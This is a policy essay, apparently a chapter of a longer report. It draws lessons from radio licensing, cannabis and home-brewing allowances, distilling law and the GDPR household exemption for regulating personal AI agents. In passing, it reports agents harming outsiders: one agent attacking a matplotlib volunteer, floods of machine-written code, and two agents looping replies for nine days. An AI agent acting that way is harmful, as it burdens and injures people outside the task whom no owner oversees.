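Most Americans can make a gun at home without anyone's permission, but they need a licence to run an amateur radio station. Those who pass an exam and accept a list of conditions can build their own transmitters and talk to people on other continents. Amateur radio shows that a government can give hobbyists wide powers by licensing them. In the 1970s the United States also tried to license the much larger group of people who used Citizens Band radio, but that licence didn't last.

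### What amateurs agree to

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American radio. Its rules for amateurs are in *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service* of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. They cover people interested in radio "solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest".

New applicants can work up through three classes of licence, each with more privileges than the last, such as extra frequencies. The Technician exam has 35 questions, and a candidate must get 26 right. The General exam adds 35 questions with the same pass mark, and the Amateur Extra exam adds 50 with a pass mark of 37. At least three volunteer examiners, all licensed amateurs, watch the candidates throughout.

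The exam gives everyone else some assurance that an operator can keep a signal where it belongs. Quello (1984) made the general case for such tests in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello*, when the FCC was reviewing them for technicians in other radio services. He argued that a minimum level of competence can save the FCC from tracking down trouble later, but complained that for years the agency had not put enough resources into preparing its tests.

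Each station must send its call sign, a code that the FCC assigns, at the end of every conversation and at least every ten minutes during one. Anyone who hears it can look up the holder. Licensees must also give the FCC a working email address and can lose their licence if the FCC's emails to it bounce.

A licensed control operator is responsible for what an amateur station transmits. If the owner lets another amateur run the station, both are equally responsible. Some stations can run unattended, including repeaters, which relay other people's signals to extend their range. Unattended operation is the closest parallel in the rules to a home agent, because the equipment can act while its owner is asleep. If an FCC regional director gives notice that an unattended station is causing harmful interference, automatic operation must stop and can't resume without the director's approval. The rules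 excuse a repeater's operator if it inadvertently relays somebody else's unlawful message. An owner whose agent forwarded a malicious email might want the same excuse, but it wouldn't cover messages the agent wrote itself.

Amateurs can't transmit for pay, for an employer or in their own financial interest, with a few narrow exceptions, such as for teachers who use a station in class. The rule is stricter than the EU's test for personal use of AI, which allows occasional income. It also stops businesses from moving onto frequencies that cost nothing to use.

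The rules also forbid messages "encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning", again with some exceptions. Anyone with a receiver can therefore check what amateurs are doing. Without this rule, the ban on paid use would be very hard to enforce, since a taxi firm could scramble its calls.

Finally, amateurs must use the least power that will do the job, and never more than 1,500 watts. They must also check how much radio energy reaches people nearby. They can apply the looser limit meant for workplaces to their own household, if its members have had suitable training and information, but must apply the stricter limit for the general public to their neighbours. The FCC thus lets people accept more risk in their own home than they may impose on their neighbours.

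### What they get in return

In exchange, amateurs can do things that most companies can't. A company must have the FCC certify the design of an amplifier for amateur stations before making or importing it. An amateur can build or modify one without certification and sell it to another amateur. The FCC's *Amateur Radio Service* mentions 29 frequency bands and some 1,300 types of signal, which leaves a lot of room to experiment. Businesses usually have to use approved equipment on particular channels.

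In January 2026 the FCC released a draft order that would exempt amateurs from reporting ties to foreign adversaries, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Poised to Exempt Amateurs from Foreign Adversary Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The FCC essentially tests the person instead of the machine. That makes sense when every machine is different and its builder understands it. A similar licence for AI agents would suit a programmer who writes an agent from scratch better than someone who installs OpenClaw from a guide.

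### How amateurs police each other

The United States has roughly three-quarters of a million licensed amateurs, far more than the FCC's staff could listen to. The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* therefore let the FCC use unpaid amateurs to run exams and listen for violations. These volunteers can collect evidence and send advisory notices but can't punish anyone.

The American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association of amateur radio operators, trains today's volunteer monitors. According to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*, the FCC proposed the scheme after closing several regional offices and cutting its field staff, and the agency gives priority to the cases that volunteers prepare.

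Much of the volunteer monitors' work is mild. This Week in Amateur Radio's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) describes advisories to 21 operators in 14 states whose signals went below a frequency limit during a contest. In another case, the FCC told a man in Pennsylvania that it would hold up his licence renewal while it reviewed complaints from monitors. He withdrew the application, which left him with no right to transmit. The monitors also send notices praising good operators, as This Week in Amateur Radio's *Volunteer Monitor Program Recognizes Good Operators* (2020) reports.

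The FCC handles the serious cases. The largest fine it has imposed on an amateur licensee is $34,000, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee* (2025). The licensee had interfered with the US Forest Service's radio while it and the state of Idaho were trying to direct firefighters. In September 2025 the FCC accused a licensee in Florida of making unauthorised one-way transmissions and refusing an inspection.

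People without a licence can be caught too. The FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026) describes complaints from several amateurs in Los Angeles about interference on one frequency. On two days in March, an agent used direction-finding equipment to trace the signal to a house in the suburb of Bell. In May, the FCC ordered the operator to stop and warned of fines, seizure of the equipment and prison.

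The FCC takes few enforcement actions even against pirate broadcasters, who run illegal stations for the general public. In the year to September 2025 it proposed ten fines and finalised six, worth over $5 million in total, according to In Compliance Magazine. It also sent 28 notices to property owners or managers, who are easier to find than a broadcaster and can often have the station removed.

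The licence may not be the reason for this fairly orderly picture, because people who sit an exam for a hobby are probably careful to begin with. Fines would also be low in number if the FCC rarely looked for violations. The better evidence is that amateurs notice interference, complain about it and help to stop it, and that this works with few officials.

### What happened to Citizens Band

The FCC created a radio service for ordinary citizens in 1945, but few people could afford the equipment. In 1958 it opened Citizens Band (CB) on frequencies that suited cheaper sets, for short-distance calls by businesses and families. Applicants took no exam and gave little more than a name and address.

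Truck drivers took up CB radio in the 1970s, partly to warn each other about police speed traps, and it then became a national craze. AP (1977) estimated that about 20 million sets were in use by 1977, and that Americans had bought more of them in 1976 than in the previous 28 years combined.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied CB at the start of the boom in *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) and again after it in *FCC Can Further Improve Its Licensing Activities* (1983). The table adds figures from the article *Rebel convoys* and from the FCC's *Request for Authority to Dispose of Records* (1977), in which the agency asked to destroy old application forms.

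| When | CB licences or applications | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 40,000 licences, all citizens' services | GAO |
| June 1975 | 1.5 million licences | GAO |
| 1976 | 4.8 million applications | *Rebel convoys* |
| Mid-1977 | 1 million applications a month | FCC |
| Fiscal year 1978 | 2.8 million applications* | GAO |
| Fiscal year 1982 | 610,000 applications* | GAO |

*Includes licences for radio-controlled devices.

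In 1975 an FCC examiner spent an average of about two minutes on each application. At that speed, a million applications a month would take 33,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 200 people. The peak can't have lasted long, given the total for 1978, but buyers were waiting months for a licence even before it. The FCC responded by giving them a temporary permit when they bought a radio, according to May's (1976) White House memo, *Citizen Band Radio*. That pleased manufacturers and users, but the FCC no longer checked anything before people went on air.

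### Why CB licences didn't control CB users

According to the 1975 audit, enforcement was going badly. The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB in a year, more than half of all its complaints about radio interference. It cited users most often for breaking the rule on call signs, as many people preferred names like "Silver Fox" and "Bootlegger". When a user gave no call sign, inspectors had to drive around with direction-finding equipment, and finding one person could take an hour. The FCC had planned 13 travelling teams but could pay for only four, and their visits to a city didn't reduce violations permanently.

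Fines worked poorly too. Between 1972 and 1974 the FCC assessed $488,000 in fines on CB users and collected about $106,000, or 22%. Much of the gap arose because the FCC routinely cut $100 fines to $25. If someone refused to pay, the government had to investigate whether they had enough assets to pay before it went to court, and federal attorneys were reluctant to pursue such small sums.

The FCC could also fine only licence holders. Someone without a licence usually got a warning letter, unless the case was bad enough for criminal prosecution. A driver who applied for a licence was therefore easier to punish than one who didn't. By then, the licence cost $4 and a copy of the rules cost $5.35. When inspectors checked trucks with CB sets, nearly 57% of the operators were unlicensed.

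The disorder harmed other users. The auditors surveyed businesses whose CB licences were about to expire, and 62% of those who answered the question said that half or fewer of their calls got through on the first attempt. When giving reasons for not renewing, 80% listed congestion from hobby talk.

The FCC considered a technical fix, in which each new radio would automatically transmit an identifying code. It estimated that six to eight years would pass before most sets had the feature, because the rule wouldn't cover radios already in use. Some owners would disable it, and the FCC would still need a way to re-register radios sold second-hand. All three problems would apply to an identifier built into agent software, although software updates spread much faster than new radios.

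By September 1982 the FCC was approving only about 55,000 CB licences a month, mostly automatically, according to *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement* (Mayer, 1982). Congress thought that 2 million people, or about 10% of users, had no licence. In the same Act that allowed volunteers to examine amateurs, Congress let the FCC drop the CB licence requirement. An FCC official said customers would then only have to "buy a radio and turn it on", and the licence ended in 1983.

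The number of CB users overwhelmed the licensing system in the mid-1970s, and this is the usual explanation for why the licence was dropped. But the craze was over by 1983, and annual applications had fallen by nearly four-fifths since 1978. The 1983 audit reported that ending CB licences would save only about ten staff-years. By then, the better reason to drop the licence was that it required no test and helped to catch hardly any rule-breakers.

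Britain had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It issued about 350,000 CB licences in the first year of its service, but only 36% of those from the first month had been renewed when a minister answered questions in Parliament, according to Hansard (1983). Presumably some of the other users had stopped using their radios and some had carried on without a licence. When most entries in a register lapse within about a year, the regulator can't use it to tell the two groups apart.

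### CB without a licence

CB users no longer need a licence, but the 1982 Act requires them to follow all the other rules, and the FCC still bars anyone who is under one of its cease-and-desist orders. Almost anybody else can use CB for personal or business purposes, so the regime treats households and companies alike.

The main protection is now in the equipment. CB sets are limited to 4 watts, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Citizens Band Radio*, so a careless user can't do much damage with a legal one. In the 1970s people got round such limits with amplifiers that cost less than $85 and raised a set's power about tenfold. The FCC responded in January 1975 by banning the sale of these amplifiers as well as their use. It targeted suppliers because it couldn't inspect millions of cars.

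American walkie-talkie rules grade permission in another way. Two services share some channels, and neither requires an exam. As the FCC explained when it revised the rules, the weaker service needs no licence, while the one with a longer range does.

### Devices built at home

Radio law also has an exemption for people who build their own devices. Many low-power devices need the FCC's authorisation before a company can sell them. eCFR's *Home-built devices* waives this requirement for people who make no more than five of a device for their own use, provided that they don't market them or build them from a kit.

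Under the exemption, hobbyists avoid the paperwork but keep most of the responsibility. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Home-built devices* (2013) recognizes that an individual may not have the instruments to test whether a device complies. The builder must still use good engineering practice and meet the technical standards as far as practicable. The owner must switch off a device that causes harmful interference when the FCC says so.

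This would be a sensible model for people who write their own agents, and it could fill the gap in the EU's AI Act, which exempts private users but doesn't clearly exempt private builders. Hobbyists wouldn't need a conformity assessment or a quality management system, but they would have to follow ordinary security advice as far as they could and stop their agents after a justified complaint.

The radio rule excludes kits regardless of how much work they leave to the buyer, a question that has caused American regulators difficulty with gun kits. By analogy, somebody who installs OpenClaw has used a kit, and design duties would naturally fall on its suppliers. The limit of five devices would be harder to copy, because five home-made transmitters can cause a limited amount of trouble, while one agent can write to as many people as its owner's budget allows.

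### How agents compare with radios

Amateur radio depends on a few favourable conditions, and agents meet them only in part.

**Radio users share a scarce resource.** Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so amateurs need rules to enjoy the hobby. Agents also compete for a scarce resource, other people's attention. The matplotlib volunteers who had to read a flood of machine-written code were in a similar position to the businesses that couldn't get a call through on CB. But unlike radio users, the agents' owners suffer little or not at all from the congestion.

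Amateur radio operators notice at once when somebody jams a frequency, and an inspector can follow the signal to a house. Someone harmed by an AI agent may not realise that an agent was involved, and the agent's messages arrive through an email provider or a website, so an inspector has no radio signal to follow. A court can order companies to hand over account records, but that takes longer than tracing a radio signal, and the records may lead only to a rented server and a false name.

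The ban on coded messages can't apply to agents either. An agent that logs in to a bank has to encrypt the connection, or thieves could read the password. Amateurs can police each other because they give up their privacy on air, and nobody could reasonably ask agent owners to do the same. Inspecting an agent would also be much more intrusive than inspecting an amateur's equipment and station records.

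OpenClaw has the beginnings of a community with a reason to police itself. Thousands of people have reported problems or contributed code, and repeated warnings seem to have persuaded many owners to close exposed control panels. These enthusiasts could probably write a decent exam and handle complaints. However, the 1982 Act allowed volunteer monitors for CB as well as for amateur radio, and it couldn't create the shared pride in good operating that makes amateurs want the job. Most agent owners want their email sorted and have no interest in other people's agents. That could change if websites began to block all agents because of a few bad ones, since careful owners would then lose access too.

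OpenClaw may have anywhere from a few hundred thousand to a few million users, and the low end of that range is smaller than American amateur radio. But amateur radio built up its clubs and examiners over a century, while OpenClaw went from a weekend project to worldwide popularity in about three months. Testing a million owners in groups of 20, with three examiners per group, would take 50,000 sessions and 150,000 volunteer shifts.

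### Where an agent licence could work

A licence for every personal agent would very likely fail as CB radio licensing did. The software is free and works straight away, so many people would never apply, and officials would struggle to find them. Faced with a backlog of applications, the government would be tempted to approve everyone automatically. Its register would then list the more law-abiding owners, and many of their addresses would be out of date.

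A licence for agents may be easier to enforce than the CB licence was. A CB set worked just as well without a licence, but banks and shops could turn away an unlicensed agent, as proposals to register or license agents intend. An agent that only sends email could still operate without a licence, as Silver Fox did.

The amateur radio model looks more promising for a small group of owners who want unusual powers, such as letting an agent spend thousands of dollars without approval or contact hundreds of strangers a day for a research project. It would be fair to require an exam and a public identifier in exchange for those powers, and applicants would have a reason to comply. Everyone else could use agents with safe default settings and no licence, much as they use CB radios and low-power walkie-talkies.

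To avoid the mistakes made with CB radio, the law would have to punish unlicensed owners at least as severely as licensed ones. It should also adopt amateur radio's rule for unattended stations, so that an owner who receives a valid order has to stop the agent and can't restart it without approval. That duty could apply to all owners, licensed or not, because it requires no action until something goes wrong.

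The hard part is deciding where the licence requirement should begin. Radio regulators can measure a transmitter's power in watts, so a 1,500-watt station is clearly in a different class from a 4-watt one. Agents have no comparable unit, and spending limits and message counts are only rough substitutes.

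## Home growing, home brewing and the limits of a personal-use allowance

A licence is a lot of trouble for something most people do on a small scale, so many legislators have chosen an allowance for home brewing and home-grown cannabis. An adult can produce a limited amount without permission, as long as they don't sell it. Officials only have to count plants, which is easier than finding out why somebody grows them. But the limit only works if most of what people produce stays in personal use.

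### A number and a ban on sale

Congress legalised home brewing in 1978. A household can brew 100 gallons of beer a year free of federal tax if it has one adult, or 200 if it has two or more. Brewers can share the beer or enter it in competitions, but they can't sell it.

Two hundred gallons is about 2,100 twelve-ounce bottles, or nearly six a day. Few households brew close to that much, and officials don't routinely check. Home-brewed beer probably stays personal mainly because shops sell good beer cheaply, so a brewer who sold a few cases would earn very little for breaking the law.

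Cannabis is worth far more by weight, and the limits are tighter.

| Where | Limit per adult | Limit per home |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 6 plants, at most 3 of them flowering | 12 plants |
| California | 6 plants | 6 plants |
| Canada, non-medical use | None | 4 plants in most provinces |
| Germany | 3 plants | None |

Germany's cannabis rules date from April 2024. According to DIW, an economic research institute in Berlin, adults can also grow cannabis together in state-supervised clubs, but commercial sale is still illegal.

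### Why Colorado capped plants per home

Colorado's voters legalised cannabis in 2012 and allowed each adult to grow six plants. The same amendment let adults help each other grow, so one person could look after plants for a dozen friends and describe each set of six as somebody's personal allowance. Doctors could also recommend as many as 99 plants for a patient. A police officer who found 200 plants in a rented house might struggle to prove that anyone had broken the law.

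In 2017 legislators capped the total at 12 plants per home, or 24 for registered medical growers. They said criminal groups were renting houses and using the home-growing rules as cover to supply other states, where cannabis was illegal and sold for more.

The evidence came mostly from police raids and seizures. A federally funded regional drug-enforcement programme reported that highway seizures of Colorado cannabis were on average about 40% higher in 2013–16 than in the previous four years. But that figure includes cannabis from shops and commercial farms, and it depends on how hard the police were looking. Colorado's legislators knew how people were abusing the allowance, but not how much home-grown cannabis was leaving the state.

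### Canada's medical permits

A Canadian household can usually grow up to four cannabis plants for recreation. A medical patient can register to grow more, or name someone to grow for them. The number of plants depends on the daily dose that a doctor or nurse authorises.

The government's formula assumes that an indoor plant yields 30 grams and that a grower gets three crops a year, and then adds 20%. A dose of one gram a day therefore allows five plants, and 30 grams a day allows 146. One site can hold four registrations, so it could have 584 plants if each registration were for 30 grams a day.

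Around 2020, the average authorisation for home production was more than 30 grams a day, according to Health Canada. Patients who bought from licensed companies averaged about 2 grams. Some growers make oils or food, which use more of the plant, but that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference. Police have also found registered sites that were growing for illegal sale. This evidence doesn't show how common diversion to illegal sale is, because a large authorisation doesn't prove a sale and police don't visit a random sample of sites.

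The Canadian limit was weak because doctors could raise it for each grower, and some raised it a lot. An allowance for agents would have the same weakness if owners could get a higher limit just by saying they need one.

### What the German evaluation found

Germany is studying its law more carefully. In the first official report, *Evaluation des Konsumcannabisgesetzes (EKOCAN)*, Manthey, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) estimated that German demand for cannabis, including medical use, was 670 to 823 tonnes in 2024. They couldn't tell how much of it was supplied by home growers or illegal sources.

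The limits on growing and keeping cannabis at home conflict. An adult can grow three plants but keep only 50 grams at home. In one survey the median yield was 25 grams a plant, so three plants would typically produce 75 grams. The grower then has to destroy the surplus or break the law, since giving it to a friend is also illegal. In practice, hardly anyone gets into trouble. Authorities in nine states, with about 40% of the population, opened 169 cases over possession limits in the first year, and only 27 concerned cannabis at home.

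Manthey, Kalke and colleagues (2026) published a second report under the same title in April. The share of surveyed users who mainly grew their own cannabis rose from 5.4% in early 2024 to 21.4% in late 2025, according to Business of Cannabis' *Germany’s Cannabis Reform Shows No Signs of Harm its Critics Predicted* (2026). Another 35.2% mainly got it from friends and acquaintances. Werse and Stallwitz (2026) note that there was still no estimate of home growing's share of the market.

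These surveys measure diversion only indirectly. Respondents name their main source, so the surveys miss growers who smoke most of their crop and sell the rest. Cannabis from a friend may have come from a legal plant or from a dealer. The results also depend on who answers. In the evaluation team's own survey in summer 2025, 35.1% mainly grew their own and only 9.0% relied on friends.

Whether sharing counts as diversion depends partly on the definition. Sharing is illegal, but Manthey and colleagues exclude it from the black market because people usually share for free or at cost. On that view, much of the cannabis that leaves German homes may be fairly harmless. The police are more concerned, and officers told the evaluators that they can no longer use a possession offence to start wider investigations. Fully exempting personal agents might create a similar problem, because a regulator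 would lose an easy reason to question an owner who was secretly running a business.

The growers' clubs were supposed to do the most to displace the black market. They need official approval and can have up to 500 members. In 2024, ten clubs reported a total harvest of about 36 kilograms, far below 0.1% of demand. Clubs could apply only from July 2024, but by October 2025 the authorities had still approved only 366. Home growing needs no approval, which is probably one reason it spread faster. People who want to run an agent at home might also prefer a simple allowance without an approval process to a permit with better terms.

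### How many growers sell

Asking growers is more direct, though they have a reason to lie. In *Home Cultivation of Cannabis in a Context of Prohibition*, a survey of people in France who use cannabis daily, 13% of the 92 home growers said they sold some of their crop. That is only about a dozen people, and all of them were already breaking the law by growing. Legal growers might sell less because they have more to lose, but they might also sell more because they have less need to hide their growing.

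Søgaard, Brummer and colleagues (2024), in *Global patterns in small-scale cannabis growers’ distribution practices*, note that small growers supply a sizable share of domestic cannabis, although people often attribute most of it to criminal gangs. Even if only a minority of growers sell, their sales can evidently matter when there are enough growers.

Diversion also has to be profitable. Colorado's growers could charge more in states where cannabis was illegal. An agent's owner would have little to gain from renting it to neighbours, who can subscribe to a hosted agent for $20 a month. The profit would come from the rules, because a company could avoid its own duties by paying hobbyists to do the work. It would save more if the gap between the two sets of duties were wider, so either lighter duties for companies or stricter ones for individuals would reduce diversion.

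### Why distilling is different

Americans can legally brew up to 200 gallons of beer at home, but they can't legally distil any spirits there. The maximum penalty for home distilling is five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to *Could you soon make your own moonshine?* (Scribner, 2026).

The federal ban on home distilling exists mostly for tax reasons. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) recounts that distillers in the 1860s evaded the spirits tax on a large scale. Congress made them license their stills and admit inspectors, and banned stills from houses and from connected sheds and yards.

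The tax on a gallon of spirits that is half alcohol is now $13.50, according to an appeals court opinion quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Home Distilling Ban* (2026). A household allowed to make 200 gallons of such spirits a year tax-free would avoid $2,700 in tax, whereas it avoids little more than $100 on the same amount of beer at a large brewer's rates. Scribner also mentions the danger of fire and contamination.

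The ban on home distilling may not last. The Hobby Distillers Association and Scott McNutt, a member whom the government had warned about his plans, sued in December 2023. Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States* reports that a Texas district court sided with them in July 2024. The court reasoned that a law can't be a tax measure if it punishes people before they owe any tax.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed in April 2026. Judge Jones warned that the government's logic would let Congress ban almost anything done at home in the name of preventing tax evasion. "Remote work may be deemed a crime," she wrote, in a passage quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise. But later that month the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in an Ohio case.

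Both courts accepted that the power to tax lets Congress demand money but doesn't by itself let it ban an activity. They disagreed about whether the ban was a "necessary and proper" way of collecting the tax. The Supreme Court agreed on October 19, 2026, to settle the question and has not yet ruled. Scribner explains that even if the challengers win, distillers could still have to get federal permits and pay the tax, and states could pass their own bans.

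The ban on home distilling has little practical effect. People still make moonshine, and the Sixth Circuit observed that the ban "apparently has not been enforced in court for a long while", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional*.

A personal-use allowance can exclude an activity without excluding the people who do it, as when a hobbyist is allowed to brew at home but not to distil. A law could similarly exempt household agents in general but withhold the exemption from, for example, an agent that probes other people's computers for security flaws.

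### When small private acts add up

Another argument for regulating what people do at home is that small acts add up. The Court may not need to consider it in the distilling case, because that case is about tax. The classic case on this argument is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal quota of 11.1 acres of wheat, meant to keep prices up. He planted 23 acres, harvested 239 excess bushels and received a penalty of $117.11.

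Filburn replied that he had wanted the extra wheat for his own farm, mostly to feed his animals and his family. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and this wheat was going to stay on the farm. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any. One farm made no difference to the price, but the amount of wheat that farmers used at home varied from year to year by more than 20% of average production. The Court held that together such farmers had an effect that was "far from trivial".

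In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied this reasoning to cannabis. Diane Monson grew six plants for medical use, which California allowed, and federal agents destroyed them. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could forbid people to grow cannabis even for their own medical use. The majority thought some home-grown cannabis would reach the illegal market, and that police would struggle to distinguish it from other cannabis.

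Justice O'Connor pointed out in dissent that the wheat law had exempted plantings of less than 200 bushels, about six tons, so *Wickard* never held that Congress could reach truly small amounts. She also objected that the government had produced no evidence that patients who grew their own made up a noticeable part of the market. Justice Thomas wrote in a separate dissent that if Congress could regulate this home growing, it could regulate "virtually anything", including potluck suppers.

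These cases decide what Congress may do, not what it should do, and a state legislature doesn't need to show any effect on interstate commerce. Their reasoning still applies to agents, because small individual uses can add up to a large effect, as with Filburn's wheat. If 500,000 owners each let an agent write to 20 strangers a day, strangers get 10 million messages a day, even though each owner's plan is modest and nobody has diverted anything.

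O'Connor's objection also applies to agents. Estimating their combined harm requires a figure for the harm a typical agent does, and nobody has one. Plausible guesses about how often agents seriously harm outsiders differ a hundredfold. Congestion is easier to prove than accidents because recipients can count the messages. The aggregation argument is therefore a better reason to limit bulk messages now than to regulate everything a household agent does.

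### Privacy at home

In *Ravin v. State* (1975), Alaska's Supreme Court focused on the home rather than the market. Police had arrested Irwin Ravin, a lawyer, for possessing cannabis. Alaskans had added an explicit right to privacy to their constitution in 1972. The court found no right to use cannabis as such, but it held that the state needed a good reason to control what adults do at home, and that the evidence of harm from private use wasn't strong enough to provide one.

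This freedom didn't cover buying or selling, use in public, driving under the influence, or possessing an amount that suggested an intent to sell. The judges wrote that privacy must give way when an activity seriously interferes with other people's health, safety or rights. Courts in other states have mostly not followed the decision.

*Ravin* fits an agent that sorts a family's papers with a model on the family's own computer, but not one that writes to strangers, because those messages leave the house. *Ravin* also suggests using limits that a bank or email company can check from its own records. Such limits are less intrusive than counting agents, which would require searching somebody's computer, just as counting plants requires going into somebody's home.

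### What could replace the plant count

A numerical limit for agents would have to count something that tracks the risk to other people and that owners can't too easily evade. There are at least four candidates.

| What to count | Who could count it | Easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | Only the owner, in practice | Give one agent the work of ten |
| Money the agent can spend | Banks and card companies | Open more accounts or use cryptocurrency |
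| New people it contacts | Email, chat and other online services | Spread the messages over several services |
| Computing power it uses | Model companies, except when the model runs at home | Switch companies or use a home computer |

Capping the number of agents is the closest match to a plant count and probably the worst way to limit personal use. One agent can do as much as its owner's budget allows, whereas a plant's yield is limited. A single agent was enough to attack Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer. Agents also start temporary copies of themselves, so the count might change from minute to minute. And a cap would discourage people from using separate agents for, say, their calendar and tax papers, each with access only to what it needs, which is safer than using one agent that can open everything.

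Money is the easiest thing to count because banks already record every payment, and they can refuse one that goes over the limit. Evading the limit takes some effort because banks check who their customers are. But a household agent mostly spends its owner's money, so the limit mainly protects the owner.

Counting messages comes closer to measuring the harm to outsiders, and email companies already do it. Google lets a free Gmail account send about 500 emails a day and a paid business account about 2,000, mainly to stop spam. For agents, it would be better to count new recipients, since 300 messages to a spouse don't affect outsiders. A limit of 20 new people a day would allow 7,300 a year, which is more than almost anyone needs for private errands.

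It is hard to define what counts as a message under a message cap, because an agent can also reach strangers through a booking form, a comment or a proposed change to someone's software. Each service can track only the activity that passes through it. A cap would usefully limit mass messaging, but other rules would have to cover defamation and leaks.

Computing power is easy to measure when a company runs the model, because the company bills for it, but it is a poor guide to harm. The two laboratory agents that kept replying to each other for nine days used very few tokens, while a programmer's agent can use millions in an afternoon without harming anyone. A fixed cap would also allow more capable agents over time, because the best models that fit on a laptop improve every year. In Montana, a limit on home computing would also have to satisfy the state's right-to-compute law.

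New recipients and money are the best of the four. The experience with cannabis suggests that the limits on them should be compatible, since German growers break one limit by staying within another. An agent's owner would have the same problem if the law allowed 50 purchases a day but only 20 new contacts, and each purchase meant writing to a new seller. Replies and order confirmations would have to be exempt.

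In Colorado, growers got round a limit per person by pooling their allowances, and the state responded with a limit per home. Agent owners could similarly get round a limit per account by opening more accounts. Stopping them would require linking each person's accounts across every service, which would amount to a register of what people do online. Without that register, some owners would evade the limit, but it would still catch the careless owner whose agent starts writing to hundreds of strangers overnight. An agent that went over the limit could be paused until its owner confirms the plan or accepts the duties of a business.

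## Where a line between personal and institutional agents could run

Numerical limits can catch an agent that does too much, but different rules for households and organisations also require a definition of a household's agent. European data protection law has needed a similar definition since 1995. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how information about people is handled in the EU, exempts anything an individual does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity".

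### The household exemption in data protection law

Without the GDPR's household exemption, people would break the law in everyday life. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of someone emailing a friend about his nephew, which normally falls outside the GDPR. Van de Sloot, in *Home is where the heart is*, finds two reasons for the exemption in its legislative history. Legislators thought private use was unlikely to harm anyone, and they saw household activities as part of the private life that the law was meant to protect. They had diaries, address books and letters in mind.

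The first big case involved Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish. In 1998 she made web pages on her home computer that described 18 colleagues in mildly humorous terms, gave some of their phone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450. The EU's Court of Justice found that her pages were not a purely personal or domestic activity, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003).

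Lindqvist had earned nothing from the pages. The Swedish government and the court's legal adviser both thought that a home page with no commercial purpose fell outside EU law, but the judges disagreed because she had made the information available to "an indefinite number of people".

According to the CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic in October 2007, after unknown people had attacked him and his family for years and repeatedly broken their windows. The camera also recorded the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. Within two days, somebody broke another window with a catapult, and the recording helped police identify two suspects. One of them asked the data protection authority whether the camera was lawful. Although Ryneš had published nothing, the authority found that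 he had broken the law by filming passers-by without their consent, not informing them and not registering the camera.

The court held that the household exemption didn't cover the camera, because it filmed a public space and was therefore "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner. The ruling didn't make the camera illegal, but Ryneš had to justify it under data protection law, where he could argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family.

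In 2018 the court applied both rulings to Jehovah's Witnesses who recorded details of people they visited while preaching door to door. The preachers argued that they had collected the information in a domestic setting. The court answered that the exemption depends on the activity of the person collecting the data, so collecting it in someone else's home didn't make it a household activity.

### How regulators have applied it

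Europe's data protection authorities thought the court had been too strict about publication. While legislators were drafting the GDPR, the authorities' joint working party refused to accept that a blog loses the exemption merely because anyone can read it. It proposed weighing five factors:

- whether an unlimited number of people can see the information
- whether the people it describes have a personal relationship with whoever posted it
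- whether the scale and frequency suggest a professional or full-time activity
- whether several people are acting together in an organised way
- whether anyone might suffer as a result

Legislators adopted neither the list nor the court's wording about an indefinite number of people. Van de Sloot thinks the second omission arguably overrules the court on that point. Regulators don't seem to read it that way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* limits the exemption to information that nobody has made publicly available. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the working party, has applied the exemption to smart glasses. According to Europrivacy, a wearer who records family or friends is exempt, but one who shares a video on a public social media account has the duties of a data controller, the GDPR's name for whoever decides why and how to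 use personal data.

The authorities have been more lenient about filming in public. The Board would let a mountain biker record her descent in a remote area for her own entertainment. Dutch guidance exempts a walker who wears a camera and keeps the footage to himself. Latvian law exempts dashboard cameras but not large-scale surveillance of public spaces.

Regulators have written much less about personal AI agents than about institutional ones. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, leaves agents "in the domestic sphere" out of its guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), though it warns that legal duties may arise there too. Britain's regulator, the ICO, also concentrates on organisations in *Tech futures*. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has come closest to addressing households. It warned both users and organisations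 about data leaks and account takeovers through OpenClaw, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor grote beveiligingsrisico's bij AI-agents*. It also counts individual citizens, such as people with doorbell cameras, among those it supervises.

### What the exemption would mean for agents

An agent that sorts its owner's letters and keeps her address book would very probably be exempt. The CJEU confirmed in Ryneš that correspondence stays personal even if it incidentally concerns other people's private lives. An agent that publishes a post about named people would be in Lindqvist's position. One that watches a neighbour's public accounts day and night resembles Ryneš's camera, though the working party thought people who collect public data for personal use might still be exempt.

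The exemption therefore mostly stops applying when an activity is directed at outsiders. Contact with an outsider isn't enough by itself, because that would exclude every personal email. The boundary is also unclear. Van de Sloot asks whether an email to 1,000 friends would count as correspondence. He also finds it odd that the law covers a camera that happens to film a neighbour walking past, but not an email describing in detail how she limped home after an operation.

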